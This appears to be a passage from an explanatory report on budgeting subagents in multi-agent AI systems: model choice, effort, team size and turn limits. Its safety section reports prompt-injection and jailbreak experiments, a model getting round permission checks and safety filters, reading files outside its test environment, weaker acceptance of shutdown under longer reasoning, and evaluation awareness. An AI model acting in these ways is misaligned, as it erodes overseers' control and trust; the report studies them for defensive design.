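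The difference may come from which agent does the hardest part. In the program-rebuilding test, the parent wrote the final code, while in the web-search test, the subagents had to find the evidence and the coordinator only combined it. Samway and colleagues didn't test a weak parent with strong subagents. The models in the web-search test were also older. Gu and Lin's newer small model searched well enough for Sol to answer 192 of 200 questions from the same benchmark, compared with 193 without the small model.

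### What a larger dollar budget buys

A cheaper model may also be the better choice when the budget is small, because it buys too little of an expensive one. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave five models 160 bookkeeping tasks with spending limits of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. They scored each answer by the share of an expert's criteria it met.

With a budget of $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria, while the much cheaper Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2%. With $50, Fable met 55.2% and Muse Spark about 52%, but Fable spent an average of $32.36 per task and Muse Spark only $5.25. A parent agent with $1 per task should choose Muse Spark. With $50, it would have to decide whether about 3 more percentage points are worth another $27.

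The models rarely spent their whole budget. At the $50 limit, they spent 64.7% of it on average. Equal limits therefore don't guarantee equal spending, which also complicates comparisons between single agents and teams.

### One agent or a team with the same limit

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that a team of agents typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same number of tokens as the team.

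*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) came closer to this by setting the same limit on thinking tokens for one agent and for five kinds of team. The questions required combining several facts. In the sequential design, a planner split the question into steps and divided the budget among agents that worked on the steps in turn. In other designs, agents debated, took different roles, worked on separate parts, or answered independently before a judge chose the best answer. The table gives average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

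| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Best of the five team designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

The single agent did better on average at every limit except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, the best team design scored almost as well. Debate beat the single agent on one set of questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main test.

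The single agent and the team had equal token limits but didn't use the same amount. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 260 tokens of visible thinking per question as a single agent and 530 as a sequential team. The single agent was right 33.1% of the time and the team 28.7%. Since the single agent did better with less visible thinking, the difference in use can't explain its advantage. The count left out the text of prompts and answers, which teams have to pass between agents.

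Tran and Kiela explain their result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. If M depends on Y only through C, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A subagent's summary of ten files can't contain more information about the bug than the files themselves. So an agent that reads all ten and uses them perfectly can do at least as well as one that reads only the summary.

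The theorem covers what information is available but not how much computation it takes to use it, and real models make poor use of long or confusing inputs. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input tokens with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single agent, but the single agent stayed ahead when they only added irrelevant sentences. The theorem also compares agents that start with the same information, so it doesn't apply if the bug hunter reads files that its parent never opens. Having a subagent read such files is one of the main reasons to delegate.

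Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how information can get lost between agents. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual members. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of trials, and groups running on other models did so in 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic doesn't report token use for this test, but a four-way discussion presumably uses more tokens than a single agent's decision.

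### Tasks that suit a team

In the largest comparison so far, Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design across six benchmarks. The average effect of using a team was close to zero, but the effect varied enormously between tasks.

A team with a central coordinator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read the news while others went through company filings or studied the effect on operations. The same kind of team lowered the success rate on a Minecraft planning test from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the ingredients and crafted the object. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, but only the crafting agent had useful work to do.

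Kim and colleagues state that they matched total reasoning tokens, but their other figures don't fit this. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and the centrally coordinated team 46.3%. But the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. Extra computation may explain part of the team's gain on financial analysis, but it can't easily explain the loss in Minecraft, where more tokens should have helped the team.

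They also estimate that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because on a set of command-line tasks the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, but central coordination lowered the success rate by about a fifth. In Samway and colleagues' experiment, teams gained most on the easier programs.

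Samway and colleagues had a different aim, which may explain the conflict. They let the team spend more and measured the improvement for each added dollar. All-Sol teams beat a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. Since every model ran at medium effort, the experiment doesn't show whether a single agent could have gained as much from higher effort or repeated attempts.

It does show that teams that delegated only planning scored about as well as teams that also delegated coding and testing, at half the cost. The agents had to discover how an unfamiliar program behaved, and several planners could explore different parts at once. On a smaller benchmark that supplied the file layout and empty functions, much of the planning was already done, and delegating the coding worked best. For the shop, this suggests using several subagents to investigate the double charges and one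 agent to write the repair.

### Coordinated and independent agents

A parent that uses several subagents can let them coordinate or keep them separate. Anthropic compared the two approaches by having Claude Mythos Preview agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In one, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the projects' core code.

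The coordinated agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones 21. But the coordinated agents used 27 million tokens and the independent ones only 6.5 million, so the gap per million tokens is much smaller, at 9.9 flaws to 3.2. About half of the coordinated agents' findings were outside the core code, where the independent agents hadn't been told to look. Without those findings, the coordinated agents found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens, which understates their rate in the core code because they spent some of those tokens elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core code.

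Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from using more tokens and searching more places. A parent might get some of the same benefit by giving independent subagents a wider area to search, though Anthropic didn't test this. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so together they found more than either did alone.

When Samway and colleagues let agents message each other while they worked, Sol teams didn't improve and Luna teams did worse. Agents running on the same model can make the same choices independently. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents created a branch of the code with the same name. If they share mistakes as readily, adding more agents will improve reliability less than it would if their errors were independent.

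### How the parent divides the work

Good results from a team also depend on how the parent assigns the work. In *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours to build a server for a large language model on four GPUs (the processors that run such models). They scored each server by its simulated income per GPU-hour. In a further test, they required two of the agents to start at least five subagent tasks. The table includes Opus 5.5's results at other effort settings for comparison.

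| Agent | Effort | Subagents | Income | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Maximum | None | $9.70 | $42.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Maximum | Required | $2.09 | $69.86 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | None | $7.31 | $55.83 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | Required | $10.32 | $101.63 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | None | $11.07 | $90.77 |
| Opus 5.5 | Maximum | None | $11.52 | $140.42 |

Requiring Sol and Opus to use subagents multiplied the cost by 1.6 for Sol and 1.8 for Opus, but it raised Opus's income and cut Sol's by nearly four fifths. Opus started six subagents and gave each one working on performance its own GPU, so they could measure whether their changes helped. Sol started 18 but kept almost all the GPU work for itself. It assigned them small improvements to the existing server, whereas it had redesigned the server when working alone.

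One of Sol's subagents advised against a redesign, and Sol followed the advice. Sol used about 28% of its actions to coordinate and completed only 8 full tests, compared with 21 when it worked alone. The subagents accounted for about two thirds of the cost, but much of what they wrote never reached the server. Sol had given them plenty of tokens but no way to test their ideas, and a larger thinking budget wouldn't have fixed that.

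Even Opus's success is weak evidence for delegation. Opus earned more working alone at medium effort than the team did, and it cost about $11 less. When it worked alone at high effort, it stopped after 7.2 of its 12 hours, so requiring it to delegate may have helped partly by keeping it working. Each row of the table is also a single run on one task, and a repeat could give quite different results.

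### How many subagents to use

The best number of subagents depends on whether each new one adds to the total budget. Samway and colleagues gave a Sol parent between 2 and 16 Luna subagents and let the total cost rise with team size. Teams that delegated planning kept improving up to 16 subagents, where they scored within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less. Teams that delegated coding or testing stopped improving after four subagents. Additional planners kept learning more about the program, while additional coders mostly split the same work into smaller pieces for the parent to combine.

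If the total budget is fixed, every new subagent leaves less for the others. Kim and colleagues conclude that in teams of more than three or four, each agent has too little left for reasoning. In their data, the number of turns rises faster than the number of agents. Their formula implies that a team of six takes about 2.9 times as many turns as a team of three, but this is a rough estimate because they fitted the formula to averages from quite different team designs.

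Token use per agent can also be a misleading way to choose a team's size, because the parent has to budget for the whole team's tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studies teams of agents that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, but total use kept rising as teams grew.

### Whether models delegate well on their own

Models differ in how often they delegate. Benchek and colleagues ran eight models in software that allowed subagents. Claude Fable 5 used them in 89% of its runs and started 4.9 per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 used them in 12 to 13%. Frequent delegation wasn't associated with better results. Fable scored 0.8 percentage points lower than it did in simpler software without subagents, a difference well within chance. Grok 4.5, which delegated in 69% of its runs, had the only statistically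 significant gain, 7.5 points. The two programs also differed in other ways, such as how they handled repeated tool calls, so subagents may not be the reason the scores changed.

The same model can also delegate at very different rates in different software. GPT-6.1 Sol started subagents on 98% of Gu and Lin's DeepSWE tasks, where it ran in Claude Code. In Zhou and colleagues' server test, where it ran in Codex, it started none until the researchers required it to. The tasks also differed, but a developer can't assume that a model will delegate whenever it would help.

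Training could improve this, but the gains in *SearchSwarm* and *Thinking Before Thinking* may come partly from extra computation rather than better delegation. A better test would compare the same model before and after training, with the same subagents and total computation.

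## Experiments on reasoning length, model strength and safety

Giving a subagent fewer tokens or a cheaper model may also change how safely and predictably it works. Experiments only partly support the idea that a subagent has fewer chances to go wrong when it thinks less, and the idea that a weaker model can do less harm. The experiments concern two different choices, since a token budget changes how long one model reasons, while switching to another model also changes the training, which can affect safety more than size does.

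### Tasks where longer reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 almost always gave the right answer, two, when it didn't reason first. As its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90%, and to about 80% when the irrelevant text was Python code. OpenAI's o3 got better at the Python version with a larger reasoning budget, so the effect depends on the model.

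In another task, models had to predict 500 students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. When Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding 8 or 16 solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this. A parent agent that wants a subagent to think at length could include solved examples in the subagent's brief.

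Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to mislead models, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. They also let models reason freely on 200 logic puzzles and ranked five answers to each puzzle by length. The longer answers were less accurate, but when they asked models to reason longer, the results were mixed. A plausible explanation is that a model reasons longer when it is already stuck. If so, a smaller budget would stop it sooner without helping it find the answer.

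Some of the safety questions were about being turned off, such as how the model would feel about being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend. These are multiple-choice answers, so they don't show that Sonnet 4 would resist a shutdown. But a developer who tests a subagent at low effort and then runs it at high effort could miss such a change.

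### How consistent the errors are

Predictability depends partly on whether a subagent makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally ran each model at least 30 times per question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. A bug hunter has high bias if it blames the same wrong file every time, and high variance if it blames a different file each time. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

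On science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice safety questions, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. But when Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same science question or coding task, error-incoherence was still much higher in the longer half. The longer runs were wrong about as often as the shorter ones, but in more varied ways.

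When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Cutting a subagent's budget in advance would therefore probably make its answers slightly worse and no more consistent. The parent can still treat an unusually long run as a sign that another run might well give a different answer.

Averaging several answers works much better. With o4-mini, averaging E answers to the same question divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. Suppose a subagent's error is 0.10, of which 0.04 is bias² and 0.06 is variance. Averaging six answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and halves the total error to 0.05. More answers can't bring the error below 0.04, because averaging doesn't remove bias, just as voting doesn't remove failures that all voters share. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is impractical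 for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo one attempt before it makes the next.

### Thinking time and planted instructions

Evidence that more thinking improves safety is strongest for resistance to prompt injection. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave questions to OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, along with web pages that contained both the answers and planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". The share of runs in which the attack succeeded fell to zero in most settings as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained them against these attacks.

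Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 people to try to make o1-preview break its content rules. The model ran at five levels of reasoning, and the attackers didn't know which level they faced. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of prompts from other levels | Average attempts before a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
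| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest level was clearly the easiest to attack. Each success rate comes from 80 prompts, so the differences in that column between the top three levels could easily be due to chance.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar effect in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. As they raised QwQ-32B's reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. The prompts told the models not to follow instructions in the data, and the researchers think the extra tokens helped the models notice and apply that rule.

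More thinking helps less when there is no clear rule to apply. Zaremba and colleagues had an attacker program rephrase harmful requests until they looked innocent, and the attacks soon succeeded at every reasoning level. Wu and colleagues also found that refusals of harmful requests hardly changed with the thinking budget. If the brief doesn't specify whose instructions the subagent should follow, a larger budget may not help it decide.

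A medium reasoning budget can leave a subagent more vulnerable to some attacks than either a small or a large one. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer to a sum. The attack failed when the model reasoned very little, probably because the model didn't do enough work to follow the attacker's pattern. With more reasoning, the attack's success rate rose and then fell to zero.

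Attackers can also try to reduce the subagent's thinking. Zaremba and colleagues describe a "Think Less" attack, a prompt that gets the model to answer quickly, which makes the model easier to mislead. o1-mini was much more vulnerable to this attack than o1-preview. The parent can watch for it by counting tokens and checking any subagent whose use drops suddenly, for example from its normal 5,000 to 200.

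*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that more reasoning improves resistance to attacks most in models that already resist them well, and that model size doesn't explain the difference. Extra tokens don't make up for poor training, so a parent that has only a poorly defended model should keep it away from untrusted pages.

### Comparing stronger and weaker models

Larger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of their error can come from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues measured this share, called error-incoherence, in Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters answering general-knowledge questions. It fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose because bias fell faster than variance, though this trend was noisy.

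A model isn't necessarily less predictable because variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.28 and a variance of 0.12, so its error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 30%. A large model with a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06 has an error-incoherence of 60%, but its variance is half the small model's. The small model is more predictable only in that the parent can learn which mistakes to expect.

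Anthropic publishes safety tests of each new model in a system card. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares models of three sizes. Sonnet is the smallest and Mythos the largest, and Fable is Mythos with extra safeguards. The first two columns show how often each model refused malicious requests. The last column shows how well a version with reduced safety training ran a simulated voter-suppression campaign, with a maximum score of 32.

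| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Malicious computer tasks refused | Campaign score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 84.7% | 18.5 |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 93.8% | 23.5 |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 85.7% | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 85.7% | 29.5 |

Refusals matter in delegation because a subagent that refuses harmful instructions can stop a parent that an attacker has misled. In these results, refusal rates don't follow model size. Opus 5 refused the fewest coding requests and the most computer tasks. Opus 5.5 matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on many capability tests, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. The campaign scores do rise with capability, although the fully trained models refused to run the campaign. In a second campaign, meant to inflame social divisions, Opus 5 scored higher than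 Mythos 5.

Resistance to planted instructions also depends on more than size. The security company Gray Swan tested models with 1,804 attacks from public hacking competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 6.5% of the time against Fable 5, 4.8% against the smaller but newer Opus 5, and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Claude models ran with filters that passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8.

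These rates also depend heavily on which attacks the test includes. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. By September, Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8%. Real attackers can invent further attacks, and a parent with many subagents reading web pages gives them many attempts.

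A small model can be fairly safe. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from October 2025, describes the safety of this small, fast model as comparing favourably with that of the company's other models at the time. A large model can also be vulnerable to the same attack as a small one. VentureBeat reports that the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in a file that made Claude send private data to an attacker. The attack worked on both Haiku and Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

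### Staying within the task and admitting failure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model did better than any earlier Claude model on an automated audit of misaligned behaviour. It did better than the smaller Sonnet 5 and the larger Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 later did slightly worse than Opus 5 overall. A parent agent therefore can't rank these models' safety by size alone.

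Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had completed a task, and both improvements matter for delegation. But in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, it started subagents with their permission checks turned off, or worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task. That rate could still mean dozens of cases in a million responses, which is a good reason to enforce permissions outside the model.

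A model can also be more accurate without being more honest about its uncertainty. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

A stronger subagent can give more right answers but also more wrong ones, so whether a parent should prefer it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose one subagent answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and admits it doesn't know the other 30. A stronger one gets 60 right and 25 wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one loses c, the totals are 50 − 20c and 60 − 25c, so the stronger subagent is better only if c is less than 2. For a question such as which database table is safe to delete, c is probably far higher than 2.

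Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than recent Claude models to say something it knew was false when it was instructed to and judged the harm to be low. So a parent should probably ask a subagent "does the library fit?" rather than tell it to "confirm that the library fits".

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model sometimes stops before finishing a long task, more often at low and medium effort. It may end with a list of what remains, offer to continue, or give up at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. A parent agent that reads the subagent's report can usually spot this and restart the work, so stopping early is much less dangerous than falsely claiming success.

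### How a delegate's error reaches the parent

A parent agent's extra thinking doesn't make its subagent more careful, because it comes after the subagent has decided which files to open and what to leave out. Suppose a subagent's report is right 90% of the time, and the parent acts correctly on 99% of correct reports but never notices a false one. The system then succeeds 89% of the time, and acting correctly on every correct report would raise this only to 90%. Halving the subagent's error rate would raise it to 94%, as would catching half of the false reports and redoing the work.

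It is less clear whether more thinking helps the parent catch a false report. The experiments on planted instructions suggest that it could, because models that reasoned for longer were better at ignoring text they shouldn't obey. The fruit-counting test suggests the opposite, because Opus 4 paid more attention to irrelevant text as it reasoned for longer. A false report is harder to deal with than planted instructions or irrelevant text, because the parent asked for the report and has good reason to use it. None of these experiments gave a parent a false report from its own subagent, so they are only indirect evidence.

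In Zhou and colleagues' server test, the parent agent, Sol, followed a subagent's bad advice against a redesign, which was probably part of the reason Sol's income fell.

A parent that reads the subagent's full reasoning as well as its report may notice more mistakes, but it also exposes itself to more planted text. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning stayed free of such text, whatever its final answer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, this share fell from about 90% with a budget of 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. They explain the trend with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of introducing harmful text, the probability that L tokens contain some is at least

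1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p at 1 in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Text in the reasoning can do harm only if something acts on it. A subagent that calls tools while it reasons may act on a planted instruction before it writes its report, and the parent would then see only a harmless-looking answer.

### Limited or capable delegates

The best argument for using a limited subagent is that it would be less able to carry out a harmful plan if it ever had one. The campaign scores support this. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its own reasoning, and regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. During external testing, the model read files outside its test environment by exploiting a flaw in the environment that a weaker model might not have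 found.

Test results may also predict a less capable model's behaviour better than a more capable one's. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they treat a situation as a test and let this affect a choice. It found such signs in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, it's hard to know how much of a newer model's good score would carry over to real work.

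A weak subagent's work is easier to check only if its mistakes are more obvious. Suppose a weak subagent is wrong on 20% of tasks and the parent catches 90% of its errors, so errors get through on 2% of tasks. A strong subagent is wrong on only 5%, but its errors are more convincing and the parent catches half of them, so errors get through on 2.5%. The strong subagent is safer only if the parent catches more than 60% of its errors. These numbers are invented, and a parent would need to measure its own catch rates, for example by giving each subagent tasks with known answers.

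The argument for using a capable subagent is that most harm in ordinary work probably comes from the subagent making mistakes or being deceived by others, rather than from its own plans. Sonnet 5, the smallest model in the table, did worse than Opus 5 on the alignment audit. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the four, was less likely than earlier models to ignore constraints or report work it hadn't done, and its Fable version was by far the hardest to mislead with planted instructions. Newer training may explain much of this. But *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 still shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology research, such as overestimating how new a minor variation is.

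A parent can get some of the benefits of both by giving a capable model narrow permissions. For a subagent that reads customer emails or unfamiliar web pages, the evidence supports using a well-defended model with enough tokens to apply the rules in its brief and no way to send data out. A weak model is a reasonable choice for searching the shop's own code, where attacks are less likely and the parent can open the files it lists.

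The experiments on reasoning length used models from 2024 and 2025, so their exact numbers may not hold for current models. A low thinking budget also limits newer models less. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 at low effort scored close to Fable 5.1 at higher effort levels, and the company suggests low effort for fast subagents with well-specified tasks. A parent agent that needs a cheap subagent can therefore consider either a weak model or a strong model that thinks briefly. But those scores measure capability, so a developer would have to test separately whether the model resists planted instructions as well at low effort as at high effort.

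## How deployed systems set subagent budgets

People who build agent systems can rarely test every combination of model, effort setting and team size. They usually pick limits that seem reasonable and change them when something goes wrong. A limit's use in a deployed system is therefore good evidence that it works, but weak evidence that it is the best one.

### Where builders still use subagents

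Anthropic uses subagents in many of its products, including a research system. In October 2026 it still recommended them for checking work, running tasks in parallel and giving parts of a job different permissions. But it had found that many companies were using too many subagents. Typically each team in a company built its own agent, and a central team then added a parent agent to coordinate them, so the system copied the company's organisation chart.

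Anthropic suggests replacing many of these subagents with skills, sets of instructions for particular kinds of work. The agent sees a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions only when needed. In comparisons across several companies, a single agent with skills often gave better results than a parent with subagents, in many cases at lower cost. One customer's single agent ran about twice as fast. According to Anthropic, the model no longer needed much of the older structure. These results come from a supplier's accounts of selected customers, and companies whose subagents worked well had less reason to ask for advice.

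The company now advises using subagents when a single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up, when several tasks can run in parallel in context windows that can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. By this standard, the shop's coding agent should probably search for the payment files itself unless the codebase is large.

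A small experiment supports this. In November 2026 the developer yunany90 asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 12 questions of the form "find every place where the code does this", across six open-source projects. The agent either searched by itself or had instructions to use a search subagent at one of three effort settings. Each combination of question, model and setting ran three times, for 288 runs.

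| Who searched | Haiku 5.5, items found | Haiku 5.5, cost per run | Opus 5.5, items found | Opus 5.5, cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 98% | $0.0056 | 100% | $0.16 |
| Subagent, low effort | 97% | $0.0098 | 99% | $0.39 |
| Subagent, medium effort | 98% | $0.011 | 99% | $0.51 |
| Subagent, high effort | 99% | $0.012 | 100% | $0.48 |

The subagents roughly doubled or tripled the cost and the time. They could hardly improve the results, because the main agent already found nearly everything. A much larger codebase might give a different result. The subagents also ran on the same model as their parent, whereas Gu and Lin's parent agent saved money partly by using a much cheaper model for its subagents. In 72 runs without instructions to delegate, Claude Code never started a subagent, which was the right choice for these questions.

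### Who chooses the model and the effort

A subagent's model can come from the user, a developer's fixed setting or the parent agent, so the software needs a rule for when these conflict. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists the order of priority Claude Code uses, which is different for the model than for the effort level.

| Priority | Model | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parent's choice when it starts the subagent | A general effort setting on the user's computer |
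| 2 | The subagent's definition file | A level the parent passes on at the user's request |
| 3 | A general setting for subagents' models | The subagent's definition file |
| 4 | The parent's own model | The session's effort level, if the subagent runs on the main model |

The parent can therefore choose a cheaper model without being asked, but it normally chooses the effort level only when the user requests it. The user can also override the parent's choice of model with a setting that puts almost every subagent on one model.

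A user who wants cheaper subagents can force them all to use a small model, or tell the parent to use a small model whenever the task is easy enough. Forcing the model is more predictable, but a subagent hunting for a bug then gets the same small model as one searching for files. The instruction lets the parent choose a different model for each, if it can judge difficulty. In Sun and colleagues' tests, models that chose their own effort level did no better than chance. Instructions by type of work, such as "use the small model for searches", are probably safer because the parent only has to recognise a search.

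If nobody chooses a subagent's model, it usually inherits its parent's. This default avoids giving hard work to a weak model by accident, but it also explains why yunany90's Opus runs became so expensive. It applies at every layer, so when a main agent on Opus starts a reviewer on the small model Haiku, the reviewer's own subagents also run on Haiku unless something overrides the default, even if the reviewer delegates the hardest part of its work.

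The built-in search subagent, Explore, is a partial exception. If the main agent runs on Fable, Explore runs on the cheaper Opus for most users. The parent also tells Explore whether to be quick, medium or very thorough. This sets the budget in words, so the subagent has to work out how much searching to do.

In other systems, developers make the choice when they write the program. Ten of the 13 coding agents that Rombaut studied use more than one model, mostly to save money. Prometheus uses its stronger model to analyse bugs, edit code and choose between repairs, and its cheaper model to search and run tests. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover can switch to a different model when they retry a failed task, which makes sense if the first model lacked knowledge the task required.

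Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, chooses a model for each request while it runs. It tries up to seven routing methods in order and uses the first one that gives an answer, so simple cases need little computation. One optional method runs a small model on the user's own computer, which avoids a paid call to a large model just to make the choice. This is a sensible way to limit the computation used for metareasoning, but Rombaut studied the code and not its performance, so it is unclear how often the router chooses well.

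### Limits on turns, layers and numbers

Claude Code allows up to three layers of subagents below the main conversation, and by default it refuses to start another subagent when 20 are already running. It doesn't limit the total number a session can start. These limits prevent a sudden surge of subagents, but the user could still get a large bill, because a parent could start 20, wait for them to finish and start 20 more.

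A developer can also limit a subagent's turns. In each turn the model produces some output, usually calls a tool and gets the result. Turns are easy to count, but a subagent might read a single line in one turn and write a whole file in another. A subagent's definition file has no field for a maximum number of tokens or dollars, so a developer who wants to limit either for one subagent has to estimate how many turns will fit within that limit.

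Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both enforce the depth limit by removing the tool for creating agents from subagents in the bottom layer. Those subagents can't exceed the limit, however they interpret their briefs. Because they have to do all their work themselves, a depth limit can move computation into the bottom layer without reducing it. A developer who lowers the depth limit may need to raise the turn limit.

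Some systems have different limits for different kinds of work. Rombaut found that AutoCodeRover allows 15 rounds of searching. Prometheus allows 30 steps in the part that manages a bug report and 150 in the part that tries to reproduce the bug. Reproducing a bug often takes many attempts, so a larger limit there seems reasonable, but nobody has published a comparison of 150 steps with 75 or 300.

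Prometheus also has a stopping rule that follows directly from the value of computation. It asks its stronger model up to ten times which candidate repair is best, and stops as soon as the remaining votes can't change the winner. If the first six votes agree, it skips the other four calls, or 40% of the total. This works because the program can calculate exactly when more votes stop mattering, while a parent reading a bug hunter's progress can only estimate when more work will stop mattering.

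### When a subagent runs out of time

A subagent may run out of time after finding three likely causes of the double charges but before writing its report. If the software stops it immediately, the parent loses all three. Gemini CLI gives each subagent a turn limit and a deadline timer. When the deadline passes, the subagent gets one final turn to produce its output. Rombaut found no such final turn in the other agents.

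The final turn makes a subagent less like a contract algorithm, which may return nothing if stopped early, and more like an interruptible one. The parent still has to wait for that turn to finish, so if it needs an answer in ten minutes, it should set the timer for perhaps nine.

This arrangement suits research better than changes to a program. A subagent looking for bugs can list the ones it suspects in one turn, but a subagent halfway through replacing a payment library probably can't finish or undo the job in that turn. It should work on a copy of the code so that the parent can discard an unfinished attempt.

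When a subagent reaches its turn limit, Claude Code instead returns the output so far, marks it as partial, and lets the parent resume the subagent with its full history. The mark is important because half a list of payment files looks much like a complete list.

Resuming also avoids much of the waste in the doubling schedule for contract algorithms, which restarts the work with each longer contract. Suppose a task needs 40 turns and the parent tries limits of 10, 20 and 40. Restarting each time takes 70 turns, while resuming takes 40, plus some extra computation to reprocess the earlier transcript. The parent can start with a small limit and extend it if the partial result looks promising. It can't do this with the built-in search and planning subagents, which Anthropic designed to run only once.

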